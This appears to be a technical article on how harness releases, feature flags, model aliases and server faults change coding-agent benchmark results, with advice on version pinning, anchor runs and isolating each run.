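- **Retries and stopping rules:** These determine what happens after a failed request or a cut-off response, and when the agent stops working.

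Default effort also differs between models and products. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of how often coding agents use their skills, ran each model at its default effort in its vendor's harness as of 10 October 2026. The default was medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code 2.1.296 and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex 0.162.1. If a paper reports only "default effort", readers have to work out which level the agent used.

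### How often new releases appear

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five open-source harnesses and, for comparison, two conventional developer tools between March 2025 and February 2026.

| Program | Releases per week |
|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 |
| Codex | 12.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 |
| VS Code (a code editor) | 0.8 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 |

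Most users receive fewer updates than these figures suggest, because the counts appear to include test builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in about 29 weeks, but only about 43 were stable versions, or 1.5 a week.

The study left out Claude Code because its source is closed, but its version numbers give a rough idea of how often it changes. It went from 2.1.296 on 10 October 2026 to 2.1.322 on 12 November. If Anthropic skipped no numbers, that is more than five releases a week, and a benchmark that takes two weeks to run could span ten of them.

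### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

To find out whether new releases improve an agent, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 stable releases of Qwen Code, from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3. They left out one release in which a bug disabled many of the tools. They ran every release with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, hosted on their own server so that nobody could change it during the study.

Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 trials. Annotators had estimated that a person would need less than 15 minutes for 20 of the tasks, up to an hour for 25, and one to four hours for the other five. The agent had ten minutes per task.

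The pass rate averaged 30.5%, ranged from 23% to 39%, and did not significantly improve across releases. One of the earliest releases, 0.0.14, had one of the highest scores. The rank correlation between release order and pass rate was 0.208 (p = 0.231), where 1 would mean every release beat the one before it. A rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.15 to 0.52, so a moderate upward trend is still possible.

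Token use clearly increased, with a rank correlation of 0.743. The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest ones about 668,000, a 71% rise that the paper describes as nearly double.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues point to two causes of the rise in token use. Between the first five releases and the last five, the initial prompt grew by 8% and the number of turns by 18%. The harness resends the conversation on every turn, so the tokens used by the initial prompt grow in proportion to the number of turns, while those used by the accumulated history grow roughly with the square of that number. Together, these changes would raise token use by about 27% to 39%. Something else, such as longer tool output or a few very long trials, probably explains the rest of the increase.

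The ten-minute limit may also have lowered the pass rates of later releases. If they take more turns, more of their trials could have run out of time.

A single update can have a large effect on token use. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and had the same pass rate, 26%, but its average use rose from about 217,000 tokens to 330,000. The update rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. It passed all of the project's more than 300 automated tests because none of them measures pass rates or token use on benchmark tasks.

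### Real differences between releases

Some of the change in pass rates between releases is ordinary variation between runs. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. With 50 tasks and two runs per release, this gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for the difference in pass rate between two releases. About one comparison in 20 would show a gap of more than 7 points even if nothing had changed.

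Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that the largest improvement from a single release came between 0.5.0 and 0.5.1, when the pass rate rose from 27% to 34%. They suggest that a five-line change to the default sampling settings may have helped. But across 34 steps between releases, chance alone would typically produce a largest rise of about 7 points.

The overall spread is harder to explain by chance. Scores for 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points and rarely more than 14. The actual range was 16 points, which suggests that some releases really were better than others, though newer ones were not better on average.

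### Which changes help or hurt

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also examined which characteristics of a release correlated with its results. Pass rates tended to be higher when new features made up a larger share of the changed code (ρ = 0.438). These releases also used more tokens and made more tool calls.

The link with pass rate is weaker than it first appears. The reported p-value of 0.0075 matches an uncorrected test, and correcting for the 22 factors in the analysis raises it to about 0.055. The link also largely disappeared in a comparison of changes from one release to the next (ρ = 0.160, p = 0.367).

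The ratio of bug reports to feature requests had the strongest correlation with pass rate (ρ = 0.546). Receiving more bug reports is unlikely to make an agent better at coding. A more plausible explanation is that releases differed in several ways at once, including how many people used them.

The study identifies two parts of the harness as risky to change. One is the code that formats requests to the model and interprets its replies. When developers added much more of this code than they deleted, the pass rate tended to fall in that release (ρ = −0.336, p = 0.049). The correlation weakened to −0.221 after adjusting for release size. The other is context management, where additions were associated with higher token use. Security fixes were associated with lower token use.

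These results could easily be chance. Each of the two analyses covered up to 270 correlations between ten components and nine factors across three outcomes. Chance alone would make about 13 of 270 significant at the 5% level, but only five were significant in one analysis and six in the other. The results may help developers decide what to test first, but they do not show that changes to these components cause regressions.

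The paper also gives conflicting figures for some releases. It puts the increase in token use in 0.1.5 at 52% in one place and 139% in another, and the pass rate of 0.5.0 at both 27% and 32.5%. The trends across all 35 releases are better evidence than the case studies, though they come from one harness, one model and 50 tasks.

### A year-old release of Claude Code

Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on their 45 hard tasks in two releases of Claude Code about a year apart, version 1.0.100 (1 September 2025) and version 2.1.263.

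| Release | Tasks passed out of 45 | Average cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.100 | 34 | $0.73 |
| 2.1.263, first run | 36 | $1.83 |
| 2.1.263, second run | 35 | $1.51 |
| 2.1.263, third run | 35 | $1.60 |

The old release passed almost as many tasks as the new one at 44% of the cost. It did not turn on extended reasoning by default, so a typical trial produced about a quarter as much output.

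There is weak evidence that the two releases solved slightly different tasks. Comparing the old release with each of the three runs of the newer one gave 12 flips in 135 comparisons, while comparing the newer runs with one another gave six. But the old release ran only once, so any lucky or unlucky result in that run could count three times. With so few tasks, the results are also compatible with the old release being about 10 points worse.

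As in the Qwen Code study, the change in cost was much clearer than any change in pass rate. A tester who upgraded from the older release to the newer one without changing the reasoning settings could wrongly attribute the higher cost to the model.

### Three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The company's API, which developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected.

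On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Users soon reported that the program seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April. When it published its account later that month, the default was extra high for the newly released Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

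Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn. The agent kept working but could no longer see why it had made earlier edits, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped the server from reusing text it had already processed, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101.

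**A limit on reply length.** On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and, to make it less wordy, added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April in version 2.1.116.

The three changes would have affected a benchmark to different degrees. A trial that started a new session and ran without a break would not normally have triggered the deletion bug. Setting the effort level explicitly would have avoided the change in the default. But the length limit was in the system prompt, so it could affect any trial that used the standard prompt.

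### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Lowering the effort level was a misjudgment. Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, and the company accepted this in return for faster responses.

The deletion bug got through code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

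Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in performance from the length limit. Anthropic found the drop only after it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to see each line's effect.

A loss that small is difficult to detect. If the 3% means 3 percentage points and the flip rate is 7%, detecting the loss with 80% probability takes about 610 pairs of trials. One run of Liu and Han's 445-task set would not be enough.

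The three changes also overlapped and affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not form a clear pattern. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude Code had moved from reading code first towards editing it sooner. Such a shift can be visible before the pass rate changes, but old session files cannot show which update caused it.

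Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public build. It also plans to test every system prompt change on each model and release risky changes gradually.

### What pinning would have done

Version pinning means installing one exact release and preventing updates. Whether it would have helped in spring 2026 depends on when the tester chose the release.

| Change | When it was live | Release chosen before the change | Release chosen while it was live |
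|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Probably stays at high effort | Probably stays at medium unless the tester sets it |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Avoids the bug | Keeps the bug |
| Limit on reply length | 16 to 20 April | Avoids the instruction | Keeps the instruction |

The first row is less certain because Anthropic does not say which release changed the default effort or whether the change needed a new release.

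Pinning a release makes an agent more consistent, but not better. A tester who pinned a release on 17 April and kept it for six months would have kept the length limit all that time, while ordinary users lost it after four days. Rerunning tests on the pinned release would not have revealed the problem.

If a study doesn't pin the agent to an exact version, a fault can affect only some of its trials. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of software upgrades, ran its experiments between 17 April and 5 May with Claude Code versions 2.1.113 to 2.1.126. Anthropic removed the length limit in 2.1.116, so the earliest trials may have included it while later ones did not. The benchmark tested Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the two models for which Anthropic measured a drop. If one model's trials ran mostly in the first few days, the comparison would be slightly unfair.

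The timing of the change could also have skewed comparisons between old and new models. A tester who updated Claude Code on 16 April to try Opus 4.7 also received the length limit, which would have made the new model look slightly worse than it was when compared with an earlier score for Opus 4.6.

### How to pin a release

Claude Code updates itself if it was installed with the standard installer. It checks for a new version when it starts and at intervals while it runs, then downloads any update in the background. The update takes effect the next time the program starts, so two consecutive trials can use different releases.

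Anthropic documents several settings that affect updates, but some of them do not pin the program:

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| An exact version number given to the installer | Installs that release, but does not turn off later updates |
| The `stable` channel | Follows releases that are about a week old and skips those with major regressions |
| `minimumVersion` | Stops updates from installing an older release, but allows newer ones |
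| `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` | Stops background updates, but still allows manual ones |
| `DISABLE_UPDATES` | Blocks both background and manual updates |

To pin an exact version, a tester can install a numbered release and set `DISABLE_UPDATES`. Administrators can also set a minimum and maximum version, and Claude Code won't start if its version is outside that range. Setting both to the same version would stop a trial from running on the wrong release. The tester should still record the output of `claude --version` for each trial, since a computer can have more than one copy installed.

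Whether an agent updates itself also depends on how it was installed. Copies installed through Homebrew, WinGet and the Linux package managers do not update themselves by default, but an ordinary system upgrade can replace them.

A version number is useful only while the tester can still get that release. The safest option is to store the program file, either on its own or in a container image with everything else the trial needs. *AgenticVBench* used container images that fix the version of each harness. Anthropic publishes a checksum (a short value calculated from a file's contents) for each program file, so a tester can confirm that a stored copy is intact. From version 2.1.89, Anthropic also signs the list of checksums, so the tester can check that the list is genuine.

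Some studies report a range of releases instead of one. Liu and Han describe their Claude Code versions as pinned, but several of their models ran on releases between 2.1.259 and 2.1.273. Reporting the release used in each trial would let readers check whether results changed within that range.

Even an exact pin covers only the installed program. Remote switches and changes to the model's servers can still alter the agent.

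### When a new model needs a newer program

A tester may have to give up a pinned release to test a new model. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three levels of security restrictions. They ran Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which they pinned at version 2.1.206.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after those runs finished. Claude Code did not recognise the model's name until version 2.1.219, and requests from 2.1.206 failed before the agent received a usable reply. Davidovich and colleagues excluded those failed attempts and ran Opus 5 on 2.1.220, which added only reliability fixes to 2.1.219. They did not rerun the other three Claude models because of the cost and to keep the original setup.

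The exception has little effect on the main result, which compares each model under tight restrictions with the same model under none, because all the Opus 5 trials used one agent release. But a difference between the Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 results may also reflect changes to the agent, since the releases used for the two models are 14 version numbers apart.

An older program can still work with a newer model. Liu and Han ran the same Opus 5 model in the much older version 1.0.100. They may have reached the model differently from Davidovich and colleagues, who used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. Version 1.0.100 also leaves extended reasoning off by default, so its requests may have avoided whatever caused the failure. A short trial with the pinned release is therefore worth doing before upgrading.

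### Separating the release from the model with an overlap run

If an upgrade is unavoidable, the tester can measure its effect by doing an overlap run, in which the same model does the same tasks on both the old and the new release.

Suppose model A passes 60% of tasks on the old release. Model B works only on the new release, where it passes 70%. The tester then runs model A on the new release, and it passes 64%.

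| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 64% |
| Model B | Does not run | 70% |

The 10-point gap between the original scores now splits into two parts:

70 − 60 = (64 − 60) + (70 − 64)

The new release accounts for 4 points with model A. The fair comparison between the models is their 6-point difference when both use the new release.

Both parts are estimates. With 445 tasks, one run on each release and a flip rate of 7%, the 4-point effect would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. Both estimates use the 64% score. If luck raised that score by 1 point, the effect of the release would look 1 point too large and the difference between the models 1 point too small. Repeating the run of model A on the new release therefore improves both estimates.

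The tester should not add 4 points to every other model's old score, because a release may help one model and hurt another. Differences between harnesses can vary by model in the same way. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses with one model and led with another. Rerunning two or three older models shows whether the release affects them similarly. Nobody can measure the upgrade's effect on model B, because B never ran on the old release.

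An overlap run can be much smaller than the original study. *Permission Denied* ran 801 trials per model, so repeating the other three Claude models in full would have taken 2,403 trials. Rerunning one of them without security restrictions would have taken 267. If 10% of outcomes flipped between releases, those 267 trials would measure the newer release's effect on that model to within about 4 percentage points.

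Testers should run the old and new releases over the same hours, which is possible only while the older model is still available. METR, which estimates how long a task AI models can complete, moved its tests to the Inspect framework and produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer public (METR, 2026). The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. But METR changed its set of tasks at the same time, so the comparison does not show the effect of the new framework alone.

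Another option is to start a new series of results, as the research organisation Epoch AI did on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page in February 2026 after a major upgrade to the harness, test environments and token limits. When Epoch AI reran key models, their scores rose significantly. Its default graph now shows only results from the new version, which prevents readers from comparing old scores with new ones. The reruns measure the combined effect of all three changes, not the effect of the new harness alone.

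## Changes that a pinned version does not stop

Suppose a tester stores the program file for one release of Claude Code, blocks updates, and runs the same tasks on Monday and Thursday. The agent may still behave differently on the two days, for several reasons.

| What changes | Example | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flags | A tool becomes available in the second session | Turn off flag fetching, or record that it was on |
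| Rollouts by account or plan | Two subscriptions have different default models | Set the model and permission mode explicitly |
| Model names | A name stays the same while the vendor updates the model behind it | Use an exact version name if there is one |
| Model serving | The vendor retires older hardware | Record the date and repeat a fixed test |
| Faults | Some requests go to the wrong servers | Record the date and check incident reports |

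### Features that depend on fetched flags

According to Anthropic, the features that Claude Code turns on through fetched flags include several that could affect a benchmark:

- the advisor tool, which lets the model consult a second model in the middle of a task
- starting sessions in auto mode by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans
- the PowerShell tool on Windows machines that also have Git Bash (without the flag, commands go through Git Bash by default)
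- a check that leaves out external tools with invalid input descriptions (without the flag, Claude Code sends the description anyway and the API rejects the whole request)

A tester can turn off flag fetching with any of four environment variables, but only the first exists mainly for that purpose.

| Variable | Main purpose | If the tester sets it to `0` |
|---|---|---|
| `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` | Stops flag fetching | Fetching stays on |
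| `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | Stops usage reports to Anthropic | Fetching still stops |
| `DO_NOT_TRACK` | Stops usage reports to Anthropic | Fetching stays on |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` | Stops updates, usage reports and other background traffic | Fetching still stops |

A privacy setting can therefore change the agent under test. An agent with telemetry disabled uses the built-in value of every flag, while one with telemetry enabled uses whatever values Anthropic has set that week. A tester who sets the last variable just to block updates also loses the fetched flags. Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` disables telemetry rather than enabling it, because Claude Code checks only whether the variable has a value.

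Claude Code normally skips the fetch when it reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Two teams using the same release and model can therefore have different features if one connects through Bedrock and the other directly to Anthropic.

### The first session after installation

A feature that depends on a flag can be missing in the first session after installing Claude Code. Claude Code fetches the flags during that session, so the feature is available in the next one. The same can happen after an upgrade that adds a feature.

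If testers install the agent in a new container for every trial, each trial is a first session, and the benchmark may never include features that ordinary users have from their second session onwards. Reusing one installation would instead make the first trial differ from the rest, because only that trial would lack those features.

The first session can also start in Manual permission mode on a plan that normally starts in auto mode. After a fresh installation, a scripted session can receive the flags in time to choose the right mode, but Anthropic does not guarantee this. Setting the mode explicitly removes this uncertainty. For the other features, a short throwaway session before the trial should give Claude Code time to fetch the flags.

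### Differences between accounts and plans

In a staged rollout, a vendor gives a change to some users before others. Feature flags make this possible without a new release. Two testers can then run the same program on the same day and get different behaviour because they use different accounts.

For example, Claude Code's default model was Sonnet 5 on the Pro plan and Opus 5 on the Max plan from release 2.1.219 until 2.1.280, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Since 2.1.280, the default on both plans has been Opus 5.5.

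An administrator of an Enterprise account can also set a default model for the whole organisation or for people with a particular role. Claude Code reads this setting at start-up, so a change made between two runs can affect the second. Claude Code also records an Enterprise user's saved model choice on the account, so that choice can set the default even on a machine with a clean home directory. The `--model` option overrides all these defaults.

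Codex has had feature flags in the layers between a user's request and the hardware that runs the model. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove 80 more, to simplify these layers. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup its customers used, which suggests that some had been using a different one.

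### Model names that change their meaning

A model alias is a short name, such as `opus`, that stands for a particular model. Each Claude Code release has its own built-in list of which model each alias stands for. On Anthropic's API, `opus` stood for Opus 5 from release 2.1.219 and has stood for Opus 5.5 since 2.1.280. An alias therefore keeps its meaning in a pinned release, but a program that updates itself can switch models partway through a run.

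The same alias can also refer to different models on the same day, depending on the provider. In current releases, `sonnet` means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's API but Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. A full name such as `claude-opus-5-5` avoids both problems.

Even a full model name does not always select that model. On Anthropic's API, Claude Code replaces Opus 4.0 and 4.1 with the current Opus unless the tester sets `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_LEGACY_MODEL_REMAP`. It shows a warning in ordinary text output but not in the JSON formats that adapters often use. The adapter can check the `modelUsage` field of the final result to see which model ran.

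OpenAI has used a fixed name for a model that changes on the server. It says that for *GPT-5-Codex*, "the underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated". A tester who used that name in two months could have tested two different models, even after pinning the Codex release and avoiding aliases.

Claude Code can also change models during a trial. Several recent Claude models run with safety classifiers, programs that look for risky requests, mostly in cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, Claude Code by default sends it to Opus 4.8 and continues the session on that model. Anthropic warns that this can happen on the first request, because it includes instruction files and information about the repository.

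On a benchmark of security bugs, a score for "Opus 5.5" could therefore include work by Opus 4.8. The session also keeps its original effort level after the switch, so if it started at Opus 5.5's default of medium, Opus 4.8 runs below its own default of high. If a tester sets `switchModelsOnFlag` to false, a scripted trial ends its turn with a refusal instead of changing models. This keeps the models separate but may lower the score.

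### The September 2025 faults

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Willison (2024) quotes a reply from Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote.

A model's output can change even when the model file does not. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults at Anthropic that showed this in August and September 2025.

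The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a longer context. It first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault worse, and on 31 August it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Later messages were then likely to go to the same server, so the errors could cluster within a session.

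The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code.

The third fault affected how those servers selected the most probable tokens. New code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates the calculations for the chip, which sometimes caused the servers to drop the most probable token. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

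The effect again depended on the provider. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. At the end of August, the same model and program could therefore have scored higher on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API.

McAllister says that Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error can correct it after the tests fail. The pass rate may hardly change, even though the trial uses more steps and tokens.

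Anthropic's early notices also understated the problem. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from around 9 September in which Anthropic described the misrouting as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. Three days later, Anthropic updated *Model output quality* (2025) to add Opus 3 to the list of affected models. A tester who checks for incidents only on the day of a run may wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

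Anthropic says it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Heavy traffic could still affect results unintentionally, for example by slowing responses until a trial reaches its time limit.

### What OpenAI found in Codex

OpenAI's investigation in October 2025 found no single large fault, but Tibo describes several smaller ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in the software that picks tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

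The team also compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months. They found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools and concluded that these did not affect performance.

Some unexplained declines come from the client rather than the servers. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security step that ran when Codex started had caused a fault in every release since 0.43.0, which came out on 1 October 2025. The developer reported it in January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI had tested every release from 0.40 onwards, including versions from before and after the fault was introduced, but its evaluations did not reveal it. Pinning a release earlier than 0.43.0 would have helped in this case.

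### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) shows why the choice of measure matters when studying changes in a hosted model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the share of code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the answer from running as it stood even if the code inside was correct. They also pointed out that a test of recognising prime numbers had used only primes, so a model that always answered "not prime" would score zero without having lost any ability. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The behaviour had clearly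 changed, but a model that gave the same answer every time would also score about 51%.

A more direct method compares the models' outputs. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected several answers to each prompt from an API and from a trusted copy of the model. Their test measures how similar the answers are within each source and between the two sources. If both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source.

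With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as a compressed version of the model, about 77% of the time. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a trusted copy of their closed models, but a tester can save a model's answers today and compare them with new ones next month. This takes far fewer tokens than running an agent on hundreds of coding tasks. However, the test calls the model directly, so it cannot detect a change in the agent's flags, and its calls may not reach the same servers as the agent's. It can also detect changes that don't matter. For example, after the September 2025 faults, Anthropic's corrected method of choosing tokens could give slightly different output.

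### Anchor runs

The tester can check whether the agent's results have changed by repeating an anchor run at intervals, with the same tasks, program release, settings, model name and machine each time. If the score changes, the cause is probably something the vendor controls.

Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a public tracker that tests Claude Code every day, always using the latest release rather than a pinned one. This is useful for people who let the program update, but a drop in performance could come from the new release or from the servers.

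The size of change an anchor can detect depends on ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the tester compares m runs before a date with m runs after it, using the same n tasks. If f is the flip rate between two runs with nothing changed, then

standard error of the change ≈ √(f / (n × m))

This is the earlier formula for comparing two runs, with the variance divided by m because each side averages m runs. With 50 tasks, four runs on each side and a flip rate of 13%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a change of less than about 5 points could be due to chance.

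To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of Δ at the usual 5% threshold, the tester needs

trials on each side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / Δ²

The table applies this to an anchor with 50 tasks.

| Drop to detect | Flip rate of 13% | Flip rate of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,132 trials, or 23 runs | 610 trials, or 13 runs |
| 5 points | 408 trials, or 9 runs | 220 trials, or 5 runs |
| 10 points | 102 trials, or 3 runs | 55 trials, or 2 runs |

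The 2025 misrouting would have been hard to detect with an anchor of this size. Suppose a trial on the wrong server was 20 percentage points less likely to pass, and the share of affected trials matched the share of affected requests. The average pass rate would then have fallen by 3.2 points at the peak and 0.16 points in early August. Detecting the smaller drop would have taken about 400,000 trials on each side of the comparison.

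The tester can save some money by building a large baseline once. With 40 baseline runs and four new ones, the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 1.9. Enlarging the baseline further helps little, because most of the remaining error comes from the four new runs.

Running each side's trials on a single day is risky because the true pass rate may vary from day to day. With 23 runs on each side, the formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points. If the daily variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error for comparing two days is about 1.8 points. The tester would then see a "significant" change about 24% of the time instead of 5% when nothing lasting had changed. Spreading each set of runs over ten days reduces the standard error to about 1.15 points.

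Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A tester who makes one comparison a week at the 5% threshold should expect two or three in a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, the tester would have to lower the threshold, which roughly doubles the number of trials needed. The tester can use fewer trials by running the anchor again after a first alarm and reporting a change only if the new runs confirm it.

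### Finding the cause of a change

An anchor can show that something changed, but not what changed. Microsoft advises testers to check whether the model or harness version has changed before they attribute a new score to their own work. If neither has changed, a second anchor can narrow down the possible causes.

A tester could run the same pinned release with flag fetching on and off. If the score falls only with fetching on, a flag is the likely cause. If both scores fall, the cause is probably something both runs share, such as the model's servers. A third run could call the same model from a small harness whose code does not change. If its score holds steady while both product scores fall, the problem may be in how the vendor handles requests from the product.

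These comparisons need twice as many trials per anchor as the original alarm to detect an effect of the same size, because the difference between two changes has twice the variance of one change. With a flip rate of 13%, it would take about 2,260 trials on each side for each anchor to show that a 3-point drop happened with flags on but not with them off.

Microsoft argues that changes by the model provider do not make a benchmark less realistic, because they affect the tester and the users equally. This is reasonable for a change that reaches every server, but less convincing for faults that affect only some requests, or for flags that the tester has turned off and most users have not.

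An anchor also lasts only as long as the vendor keeps serving its model. Claude Code automatically replaces old models unless the tester turns this off, so an anchor on Opus 4.1 could switch to the current Opus. If the score then jumped, the tester might wrongly report that Opus 4.1 had improved.

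## How an adapter isolates a run and disables side effects

An anchor run is informative only if every repeat starts from the same conditions, which the adapter sets up. An adapter can remove most of the hidden state on the tester's machine, but it has little control over the vendor's servers. The table lists ten steps in the order an adapter would take them.

| Step | Hidden state it removes | What it misses |
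|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh container or machine image | Files, packages and programs left by earlier trials | Anything saved in the image itself |
| Use a neutral username and folder path | Hints such as "azureuser" or "demo" | The operating system, and names inside the repository |
| Use an empty configuration directory | Personal instructions, notes, plugins and settings | Project files, administrator settings and account settings |
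| Clean the environment variables | Keys and switches from the tester's shell | Variables that a settings file sets later |
| Name the exact agent release and model | Changes to defaults and aliases | Changes behind a fixed model name |
| Turn off updates and memory | New releases and new notes during a run | Feature flags |
| Declare the plugins and tools | Extras that happen to be on the machine | A declared tool that fails to load |
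| Restrict the network | Published answers and contact with outside systems | Searches that run on the provider's servers |
| Set a time limit | Differences in how long agents may work | Slow servers, which use up the time |
| Collect the results and destroy the container | Anything the next trial could inherit | Changes to accounts and remote systems |

### Containers, usernames and configuration directories

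A fresh container inherits any hidden state in the image it starts from. If the tester signed in and tried the agent before saving the image, every trial begins with the history, settings and notes from that session. The tester can avoid this by building the image from a script that installs the agent without starting it.

Claude Code's default system prompt includes details that differ between users, such as the location of the memory directory, which normally contains the username. Anthropic's *CLI reference* describes an option that moves these details into the first user message. The model still reads them there, so the adapter has to change the username itself.

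The variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` sets Claude Code's configuration directory, and `CODEX_HOME` sets Codex's. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the Codex directory holds settings, history, logs, caches and sometimes the saved login. If the adapter points the variable at an empty folder, the run starts without any of these, so the adapter must supply another way to sign in.

Some settings come from elsewhere:

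- **The repository.** A scripted Claude Code session runs the hooks in the project's settings file and connects to the tool servers it lists, even if nobody has ever marked the folder as trusted. Codex ignores a project's own settings, hooks and rules unless the project is trusted, so a tester who trusts it may get a different result.
- **The administrator.** Organisations can send settings from Anthropic's servers. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) show that since 31 October these apply to Team and Enterprise logins without an approval prompt.
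- **The account.** Connectors are external tool servers attached to a claude.ai account. They become available when the user signs in, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

A separate test account with no connectors or organisation settings is the simplest way to avoid the last two.

### Environment variables and settings files

A forgotten environment variable can change which account or provider an agent uses. If `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` is set, a scripted Claude Code session uses that key even when the tester has signed in with a subscription. Another variable sends requests to Google Cloud instead of Anthropic.

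An adapter can delete a list of known variables, or it can start with an empty environment and add only what the trial needs. The second method is safer because it doesn't depend on having a complete list of variables to delete. Codex has a separate setting, `shell_environment_policy`, for the variables it passes to the commands it runs. The adapter can start with an empty set here too and add essentials such as the path to installed programs.

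Cleaning the shell is not enough to isolate a Claude Code run, because a settings file can override the shell's environment variables. A benchmark repository can include its own `.claude/settings.json`, and any variables in it would override the adapter's.

Anthropic gives the order of priority for settings, from highest to lowest:

1. administrator settings
2. command-line options
3. one person's settings for the project
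4. the project's shared settings
5. the user's general settings

An adapter can therefore put its variables in its own settings file and pass it with `--settings`, which should override everything except the administrator's values. Any setting the adapter leaves out keeps its value from the other settings files. The `--setting-sources` option controls whether Claude Code loads the user's and the project's files.

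According to Anthropic, several switches, including `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` and `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING`, turn on when set to any value, even `0`. To leave the product unchanged, an adapter should not set them.

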